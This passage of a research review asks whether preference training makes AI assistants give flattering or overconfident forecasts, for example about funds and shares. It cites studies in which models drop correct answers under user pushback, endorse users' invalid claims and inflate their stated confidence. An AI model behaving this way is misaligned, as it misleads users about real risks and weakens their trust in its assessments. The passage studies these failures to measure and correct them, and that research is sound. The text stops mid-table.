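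Developers can also correct the model by setting rules for its behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes rules under which an assistant asked whether to buy a company's shares should mention that broad index funds serve most people better than individual stocks, and should not change its position just to agree with a user. Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the worked example, the equivalent penalty on hopeful replies would be 0.405, equal to the raters' preference for them, and would keep their share at 20%. But developers would need a reliable way to detect hopeful replies during training, which requires knowing what a calibrated forecast looks like.

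Finally, an assistant earns no fee from the funds it recommends, so it lacks the profit motive that led the advisers in the audit described earlier to steer visitors towards expensive ones. Its developer may still benefit from pleasant conversations if pleased users keep their subscriptions, but that benefit wouldn't depend on which fund the user bought.

### Six predictions

If training on approval does produce hopeful forecasts, six things should be true. Each could turn out to be false.

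1. **Raters prefer hopeful replies of equal accuracy.** Where the true chance is 40%, forecasts of 60% and 20% are equally wrong, so raters who care only about accuracy should have no preference between them. The prediction fails if raters choose the gloomy forecast at least as often.
2. **Forecasts err upward.** Assistants should give outcomes that are good for the user higher probabilities than the rate at which they happen. An average signed error of zero or less, over many questions that have resolved, would refute this.
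3. **Forecasts move with the user's stake.** A user who gains from an event should hear a higher probability than a user who loses from it. Identical forecasts for both would count against the idea.
4. **The tilt appears at the preference stage.** If the model is just as hopeful before preference training, or if that training makes it less hopeful, approval isn't the cause.
5. **The tilt is larger where outcomes are distant or noisy.** Raters can't rely on experience to judge forecasts of this kind. The prediction is wrong if forecasts for next week are as hopeful as forecasts for the next decade.
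6. **The tilt shrinks under hindsight feedback.** If raters who see how the advice turned out produce an equally hopeful model, the missing outcomes weren't the problem.

A test of raters' preferences has to be precise, because small preferences can have large effects. If raters chose the hopeful reply in the worked example just 52% of the time, its share would rise from 20% to 36% with β = 0.1. Estimating such a preference to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 independent comparisons.

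The prediction about distant and noisy outcomes could also hold because a model's answers probably vary more on hard questions, and the formula raises the average forecast more when the starting model's answers vary more. Suppose the starting model's forecasts for a question follow a bell curve, and raters choose a forecast 60% of the time over one that is 10 points lower. With β = 0.2 and this same rater preference, the formula raises the average forecast by about 5 points if the curve has a standard deviation of 5 points, and by about 20 if the standard deviation is 10. A fair test would therefore compare near and distant questions on which the starting model's answers vary about equally.

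Hindsight feedback could also reduce optimism while making overconfidence worse. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and raters choose between forecasts of 60% and 95% after seeing whether it did. If they pick the forecast closer to the outcome, they will pick 95% 60% of the time. A study of hindsight feedback should therefore report overconfidence separately from signed error.

Not every finance theory supports all six predictions. If raters just like answers that agree with them, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, the user's opinion should affect the forecast more than how far away the outcome is.

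### Separating the causes

An experiment with people shows how to separate a general bias from one that depends on the person's stake. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. He randomly assigned them to be "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, or "bakers", who earned more if it was low, and both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy. The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', with a standard error of £123. The true difference in beliefs may have been larger, because cautious participants had a reason to insure themselves by shading their predictions towards the price that would earn them less.

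The gap was wider on charts that participants found more uncertain. It didn't shrink when the maximum accuracy bonus rose from £1 to £5. This contradicts Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people give up pleasant beliefs as the losses from holding them grow. The sums were small, but the result is a reason to doubt that paying raters for accuracy would remove their preference for good news.

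Mayraz explains the results with a formula that has the same form as the training optimum. A person's belief in an outcome is proportional to the unbiased probability times exp(ψ × payoff), where ψ measures the person's optimism. Payoff corresponds to reward, and ψ to 1/β. But Mayraz's formula describes what a person believes, while the training formula describes which replies a model gives. A model could learn to give hopeful replies without any change in its best estimate.

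In a similar experiment on assistants, a researcher could ask a model whether a regulator will approve a company's main drug by a certain date. Approval would raise the share price, and the outcome would be known only after the model had answered. The researcher would keep the evidence the same and vary the description of the user: he owns the company's shares, has sold them short, or has no position. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) similarly defines sycophancy in financial AI as mistakes a model would not have made without information about the user.

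The test needs the version with no position because models have their own leanings towards buying or selling. *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting a single neuron in each of five open models changed the model's overall tendency to recommend buying or selling. A model that leaned towards buying would seem to flatter owners even if information about the user had no effect on its answers.

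The table shows the chance of approval a model might output for two questions, one where the evidence supports 70% and one where it supports 30%. The biases of 10 and 15 points are only illustrations.

| Cause | User owns the shares | No position | User has shorted the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated) | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% |
| Optimism about the company | 80% and 40% | 80% and 40% | 80% and 40% |
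| Sycophancy | 80% and 40% | 70% and 30% | 60% and 20% |
| Overconfidence | 85% and 15% | 85% and 15% | 85% and 15% |

Optimistic and sycophantic models look the same in replies to owners, the users most studies would naturally ask about, because both forecast too high. For the short seller, an optimistic model still forecasts too high, which is bad news for him, while a sycophantic one forecasts too low. An overconfident model forecasts too high on one question and too low on the other, so its average signed error is zero.

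A model may have more than one of these faults. If it has an optimism error of 10 points and shifts its forecasts another 10 towards what the user wants, owners get forecasts that are 20 points too high, while short sellers get accurate ones because the two errors cancel. A researcher can separate the errors by calculating the average error for each group. The midpoint between the two averages estimates optimism, here (20 + 0)/2 = 10 points, and half the difference estimates sycophancy, here (20 − 0)/2 = 10 points. If the average error for users with no position is far from the midpoint, the model is not shifting its forecasts equally towards what owners and short sellers want.

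People usually buy shares because they expect them to rise, so a model that raises its forecast for an owner may be responding to what he believes or to what he wants. The test should therefore include some users with a stake they didn't choose, such as inherited shares that they expect to fall. It could also include users who, like Mayraz's bakers, would gain from a lower price, because they have to buy the shares next year at the market price. If forecasts still favour users' financial interests when the users expect the opposite, the model is giving them good news and not just agreeing with them.

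The researcher would repeat all this at each stage of training, using open models whose developers release the intermediate versions. Suppose a model gives shareholders forecasts 4 points higher than it gives short sellers after supervised fine-tuning, and 20 points higher after preference training. The preference stage would then account for 16 points of the gap. Base models are harder to compare, because one might continue a shareholder's question with the kind of cheerful answer that people give each other on investment forums.

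Half of the replies should give a probability and half should be ordinary prose, because a model could keep its number steady while emphasising the successful trials to owners and the side effects to short sellers. When Park and colleagues changed which way a model leaned, both its decisions and the evidence it emphasised in its written reasons changed. To measure the prose, people who don't know the user's position could read each reply and estimate the probability it conveys. Half of the questions should ask about rejection instead of approval, because a model that tends to say yes would otherwise appear optimistic.

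The effect of the user's position is the easiest to measure, since researchers can compare replies to the same question without waiting for the outcome. Optimism and overconfidence take longer to measure because the forecasts must be compared with outcomes. With 400 unrelated questions like those in the table, the average signed error would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. A bias of 10 points would be obvious, but an average error of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

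## What preference data and reward models reward

The claim that human raters teach assistants to be sycophantic comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The paper first shows that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. They were more positive about an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

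The researchers then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, the public set of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were, and used the comparisons to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about the same share as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

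Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. In the worked example in the previous section, a 56% preference would raise the share of favoured replies from 20% to 24% with β = 1, and to 74% with β = 0.1.

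The researchers also used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers and for training. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the reward model also favoured several other features. It picked more truthful answers when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation it was scoring. It could apparently identify many truthful answers that it didn't normally score highest.

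The 23-feature analysis didn't separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, made that separation in October 2026. Their AI grader first judges whether each claim in a user's message is valid, then rates the assistant's answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In one of their examples, a user wants to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. The assistant raises concerns, but drops them and recommends lenders after the user insists that he has done his research.

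The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test answers. In all 24 disagreements, it marked the answer as inappropriate agreement and the majority didn't, so the rates based on its grades are probably somewhat high.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied it to 41,783 graded examples from HH-RLHF and two other sets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public choose between two answers, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

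| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When the two answers differed, people picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Two other AI graders also found a positive gap in every dataset, although they often disagreed with the first grader about individual answers.

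Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right, as the gaps for different kinds of claim show.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

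When a moral claim was invalid, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured agreement much less, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured it more, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the answer that pushed back. Across all kinds of claim, preferred answers were more likely than the alternatives to contain inappropriate agreement, but by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

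A person who asks about an investment has something to lose, so it matters whether the preference grows with the stakes. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points for questions where a wrong answer could do little harm to 16.3 points where it could do a lot. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. The results may differ because Chatbot Arena's voters were often asking about their own lives, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only playing the part of a user. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers. But the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

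People preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. When a Chatbot Arena user made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters favoured the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. When users made contested claims about themselves, the answer that American annotators in Community Alignment preferred was less agreeable 34.5% of the time and more agreeable 20.2% of the time. That result comes from only 267 comparisons, but it is a reason to doubt that people always want an assistant to endorse their view of their own abilities.

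These results weaken the simple account that raters like flattery and assistants learn to supply it, but they don't rule out harm from training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many examples of people preferring agreement with valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general. Forecasts are also hard to study this way because the grader has to know whether the user's claim is valid, and nobody can yet say, for example, whether a new restaurant will survive for ten years.

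### Rubrics and user profiles

AI judges often work from a rubric, a written description of a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meaning rubrics could teach sycophancy. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric emphasising it and another emphasising its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness still included criteria that rewarded answers for validating users' views and penalised them for challenging those views.

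They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using a judge with a different rubric for each. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test questions, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap of 2.95 points is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. It was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, 5.98 points.

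A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%, so emphasising the values accounted for about 2 points of the gap and emphasising their opposites for the remaining point. The researchers picked values that were likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that a rubric can have this effect but not how often real rubrics do. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were positive and others negative.

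Information about the user had a larger effect than the rubrics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 released models 3,298 questions designed to elicit agreement with doubtful claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. A profile of somebody else made no clear difference. The effect of the user's own profile shrank to 3.87 points when a long stretch of maths and science questions came between the profile and the user's question.

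The users were invented and the questions were written to suit their profiles, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. The differences between models were also far larger than the differences the profiles made. Without a profile, Claude 4.6 Opus agreed inappropriately about 0.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 48%. If both were trained on people's approval, as assistants usually are, such training doesn't have to make an assistant sycophantic.

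### Stated confidence

The evidence that reward models favour certainty is more consistent. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 added at the end and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers attached low confidence to the better of two different answers and high confidence to the worse, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than before.

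Human raters may never have expressed this preference directly. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely include requests for a confidence score or answers that give one. The reward models may have learned to favour assured language and extended this to numerical confidence scores.

They also compared two pairs of models on commonsense questions. The models with preference training gave mostly high confidence scores, while the versions with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wider range.

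Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers that people rejected. For one model, this cut expected calibration error on school maths problems by 6.44 points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

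r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average and claims 90% confidence gains 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 points. With the same confidence, an answer one point below average loses 0.8.

Both remedies treat a well-liked answer as correct without checking whether it is true. This is reasonable for school maths but risky for long-range forecasts. If raters liked hopeful forecasts, the remedies would teach the assistant to be more certain of them.

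Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a standard ranking, with questions on maths, reasoning and general knowledge. They added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some of the answers. Ideally, a reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

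Like the reward models, Gaertig and Simmons's participants gave lower ratings to advisers who began by saying they weren't sure, though they liked advisers who gave percentages. An assistant trained with these reward models might therefore learn to avoid "I'm not sure" but still give percentages such as "57%". Leng and colleagues' results suggest that it would also learn to give higher ones.

Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' bias against hedged answers without retraining the models. They found the direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The models' average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

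The same method failed for sycophancy. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without making the reward models worse in other ways, such as making them less likely to favour agreement with users who were right. That fits the Meta results, in which agreement was often a sign of a good answer.

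None of this shows a bias towards good news, because the test questions had known answers that were neither good nor bad for the user.

### Where reward models exaggerate human tastes

A reward model can inherit a preference from people, magnify it or acquire one that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these happens by showing the same pairs of answers to people and to models. A language model had rewritten each answer to make it longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

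The reward models matched people best on lists, where they disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, answers with more of the feature tended to get higher scores from a reward model (an average correlation of +0.36) but slightly less approval from people (−0.12).

The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of that data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. The reward models seem to have amplified this slight tendency into a strong preference.

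The preference for vague answers could affect forecasts. The claim that a fund "has strong long-term potential" is hard to prove wrong, but a forecast that it has a 13% chance of beating its index can be checked using the outcomes of many similar forecasts. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness mainly on questions about language research, so the effect on forecasts is a guess. If the preference carries over, training could make an assistant's forecasts harder to check without changing how optimistic they are.

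People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so they had no overall preference for it. The reward models chose it at a similar rate, though often in different pairs. But the three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. An assistant could therefore learn sycophancy from AI judges even if human raters were indifferent to it. These three models are old, and newer judges may behave differently. The flattery was also crude, with one sample answer congratulating the user on an "insightful question" about exercise. People might respond better to subtler agreement.

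Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced several of the biases by training the reward models on extra examples in which the biased answer lost. Their disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but their disagreement about sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the extra training made them choose those answers even less often.

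### Correcting one bias and strengthening another

Developers often correct biases one at a time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can go wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a leading reward model, and in some runs subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are the words and word fragments a model writes. With λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 150-token answer loses 12. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

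| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Its stated confidence also became less useful for predicting which answers were right. A likely reason is that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and the reward model already preferred answers without it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems.

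Without the penalty, training did not change the model's confidence. This seems to conflict with Leng and colleagues' finding that preference training makes models more confident, but they started with models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had already been through Meta's post-training and may have had little room to become more confident.

The length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, although it could in principle favour sycophantic answers, which can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

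They also proved that no test on a fixed collection of answers can reliably tell whether a correction removed a bias or replaced it with another, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on what the model writes after training, and the collection may contain few answers of that kind. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

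A penalty on hopeful forecasts, like the one in the previous section, could fail in the same way. An assistant that lost reward for saying 50% might say 13% and then write three paragraphs praising the manager's career. Developers would have to check the trained assistant's prose and how certain it sounds, as well as its probabilities.

### Hopeful forecasts

These studies measure agreement, certainty and style. None compares a hopeful forecast with a calibrated one of equal quality, so they do not test the prediction that raters prefer hopeful replies when accuracy is the same.

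The Meta experiment comes closest, because one of its randomly chosen values was "realistic expectations". The rubric that emphasised this value rewarded calibrated assessments and penalised answers that inflated the chance of success. The opposite rubric rewarded answers that "project optimism, emphasize upside potential" and encourage the user's goals. The model trained on the optimistic rubric inappropriately agreed more often than the model trained on the realistic one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give only the direction of the difference in their text, and with 3,328 test questions per model, chance alone could produce a gap of one or two percentage points.

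This result suggests that an assistant rewarded for optimism may also become more sycophantic. The researchers didn't ask the assistant for forecasts, so the result doesn't show that its forecasts became more hopeful. It also doesn't show that people or ordinary reward models would reward optimism, since the rubric told the judge to do so. The realistic rubric also penalised answers that left a user's unrealistic assumptions uncorrected, and that instruction alone could explain the difference in sycophancy.

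The methods in these studies would make a direct test fairly easy. A researcher could put the previous section's two equally wrong forecasts, 60% and 20% where the true chance is 40%, into otherwise identical replies about whether a fund will beat its index. A reward model that gave the higher score to 60% might favour good news, or it might just favour high numbers, as Leng and colleagues' results suggest. To tell which, the researcher could also ask for the chance that the fund will trail its index, which is 60%. The hopeful reply would then say 40% and the gloomy one 80%. A reward model that favours hope would give the higher score to 60% in the first pair and 40% in the second, while one that favours high numbers would give it to 60% and 80%. People could judge the same pairs, which would show whether the reward model had learned its preference from them or had exaggerated it, as with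 jargon.

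## The same models compared before and after post-training

If training on approval makes assistants more hopeful, a model should forecast more hopefully after preference training than just before it. Most developers publish only the finished assistant, sometimes with the base model it came from. A difference between those two could arise at any point in post-training, including supervised fine-tuning. A few open projects also release the versions in between, so researchers can see at which stage a change took place.

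### Replies to investors' posts

The study closest to the question about funds uses posts from r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where amateur investors argue about individual shares. In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025) collected posts from 2013 to 2022 that each gave the writer's view of one company. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small chat model released in 2023, to reply to each post as a participant in the discussion. For 15,206 posts, they compared its replies with the comments people had left and with replies from the model's base version.

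They scored the replies with a language model that they call a probe. The probe reads a text and has to answer A if the share price seems more likely to rise in the short run, or B if it seems more likely to fall. The researchers take the probe's raw scores for the two letters, ℓA and ℓB, and turn them into a probability:

p = exp(ℓA) / [exp(ℓA) + exp(ℓB)]

If the score for A is higher by 2, p is 0.88. The effect of a reply is p for the post and reply together minus p for the post alone. For example, if p is 0.63 for a post alone and 0.40 with a sceptical reply underneath, the reply has lowered sentiment by 0.23. The probe measures how bullish a text sounds, or how strongly it suggests that the price will rise, and not whether the price did rise.

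The chat model was also the main probe used to measure sentiment. On this measure, AI replies raised sentiment by 0.03 on average and human replies lowered it by 0.23, so the human replies accounted for almost nine tenths of the gap. The AI mostly left the writer's enthusiasm unchanged, while other investors dampened it.

But when the base model read the same human comments, they raised sentiment slightly. It is therefore unclear how sceptical the forum was, or how much the AI differed from it. The comparison between the two AI models is more reliable, because both replied to the same posts and both probes ranked the models in the same order.

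| Measure | Human replies | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in sentiment, chat model as probe | −0.23 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Average change in sentiment, base model as probe | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.17 |
| Replies that both probes read as raising sentiment | 17% | 25–32% | 36–39% |
| Replies that both probes read as lowering sentiment | 25% | 17–22% | 8–10% |

The ranges cover three settings for how randomly the models choose their words.

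With the base model as probe, the chat model's replies were 0.108 more bullish than people's, and the base model's were 0.022 more bullish. Post-training would explain about 80% of the chat model's gap with people. With the chat model as probe, the gaps were 0.265 and 0.221, so post-training would explain only about 17%. Both results support the claim that post-training made this model more bullish, but they give very different estimates of the size of the effect.

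Agreement with the writer can't explain the whole result. If the chat model only agreed more than people do, its replies to bearish posts would be more bearish than theirs. With the base model as probe, its replies were more bullish than people's by 0.112 on bullish posts and by 0.100 on bearish ones. In terms of the shareholder and short-seller experiment proposed earlier, this looks like optimism about the company. The writer of a bearish post may have bet on a fall in the price, in which case a bullish reply is bad news. The study has no data on what the writers owned, so we can't tell from it whether the replies favoured their financial interests.

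Balasubramaniam and colleagues repeated part of the test with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 2,000 posts. It was more bullish than people by 0.563 on bullish posts and by 0.172 on bearish ones, so it may both lean bullish and agree somewhat with the post. They had no base version to compare it with, and GPT-4o-mini also scored its own replies.

The chat model also used more words that express certainty, such as "clearly" and "definitely", with 0.30 per 100 words compared with 0.10 for the base model. Its replies were shorter, so the difference per reply was smaller, at about one such word in every five replies for the chat model and one in every eleven for the base model. Telling the chat model that it was a professional investor narrowed its gap with people by 14% or 27%, depending on the probe.

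These results don't show who was right. Balasubramaniam and colleagues found that posts that scored higher once the AI's reply was added tended to go with higher returns over the next few days. But they matched about 83% of posts to returns from the day of posting, so some writers may have been reacting to a price that had already moved. Among posts matched to a later day, they found no significant relationship. Even a strong relationship would show only that the scores ranked shares in roughly the right order, which they could do even if every score were 20 points too high.

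### How Mistral trained the chat model

Balasubramaniam and colleagues discuss raters' liking for supportive answers as one way post-training could make a model more bullish, though they don't claim to have separated the effect of preference training from that of the other stages. Preference training is an unlikely cause for this particular model. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) report in *Mistral 7B* that they made the chat model by fine-tuning the base model on instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face. They describe no preference training and call the result a "simple and preliminary demonstration" that the base model is easy to fine-tune.

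The increase in bullishness therefore probably came from imitating example answers. The chat format may also have contributed, since it marks the post as a message from a user. Human approval could still have contributed indirectly. Jiang and colleagues don't name the datasets, and some of the example answers may have come from assistants that had already had preference training.

### Chances of success and chances of failure

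Cho and Koshiyama tested many more models in *OptimismBench*: 16 released assistants, and 11 pairs consisting of a base model and the chat model made from it. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop thinking of selling online. Their measure, which they call Skew, combines each model's separate answers about success and failure:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

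The paper interprets a positive Skew as optimism and reports that 14 of the 16 assistants are optimistic. But Skew depends on the sum of a model's two answers, so swapping them doesn't change it. A model that gives success an 80% chance and failure a 30% chance gets the same score as one that gives success 30% and failure 80%.

Averaging the model's answer about success with 100 minus its answer about failure gives a better summary of its forecast. This average appears in the table as the implied chance of success.

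| Answer for success | Answer for failure | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | +10 | 75% |
| 30% | 80% | +10 | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| 72% | 20% | −8 | 76% |

The last row shows real answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about the student's exam. Cho and Koshiyama describe this pair of answers as pessimistic, although the model rated the student very likely to pass.

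Skew therefore measures overclaiming, a tendency to give too high a probability to whatever the question asks about. This is similar to the lean towards "Yes" in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Overclaiming is a fault in a forecaster, and it would make a model sound hopeful to users who ask only whether their plans will succeed, but gloomy to users who ask whether their plans will fail.

Cho and Koshiyama also published the average answers to the two questions for six of the assistants, so readers can calculate the implied chance of success.

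| Assistant | Success | Failure | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

Five of these assistants count as optimistic by Skew, yet three of the five rated failure more likely than success. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which counts as pessimistic by Skew, expected success about as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 did. The assistants' Skew scores span about 21 points, but their implied chances of success span only five. No one can tell whether a 46% or 51% chance of success is too high, because the plans are imaginary and have no outcomes.

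Cho and Koshiyama used the same formula in a smaller test with seven models and ten scenarios. When the models rated how significant the opportunities and risks were, all seven got a positive score. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as optimism, but the models may simply have rated both as important. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, six of the seven got a negative score. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as caution, but those models may have been reluctant to recommend anything strongly.

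The comparisons between base and chat models need the same reinterpretation. After post-training, skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of the bias, and that the direction differs between families.

Llama 3.1 8B's two answers added up to about 102 before post-training and 122 afterwards. If the extra 20 points all went to success, the implied chance of success rose by 10 points, and if they all went to failure, it fell by 10. The published split covers none of these pairs, so we can't tell which happened. Post-training made Qwen3-14B more consistent, moving its total from 116 to almost exactly 100, but made Qwen3-4B less consistent, moving its total from about 100 to 85.

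The comparison has other weaknesses. The base versions of the two largest Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Models from one company probably went through similar post-training, so five Qwen pairs that shift in the same direction are weaker evidence than five unrelated pairs would be. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Meta's training put more weight on helpfulness and Alibaba's on truthfulness, but they present this as a hypothesis. Their results show that post-training can shift a model's stated probabilities a long way, and in opposite directions at different companies.

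*SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' judgments of 327 research proposals with experts' judgments. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly classified 92.5% of the proposals that experts considered sound, but only 19.0% of those they considered unsound. The post-trained version's figures were 92.8% and 19.2%. Both versions rated most of the unsound proposals as sound, so post-training can't have been the main cause of this model's optimism.

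A more aggressive prompt made far more difference than post-training did. With it, the base model recognised 98.7% of unsound proposals but only 3.4% of sound ones, while the figures for the post-trained model were 89.3% and 17.2%. The result comes from one model judging research quality, and the experts may be wrong about which proposals would work. Still, it is a clear case of a model that was too generous before it was trained as an assistant.

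### Sycophancy at each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed the open models SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B through training, using three tests of sycophancy. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when a simulated user objects with increasingly elaborate arguments, ending with citations. In the second, a user describes his background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with him about half the time. The third scores replies to requests for advice, including whether they validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

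The table gives the scores, where higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
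| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
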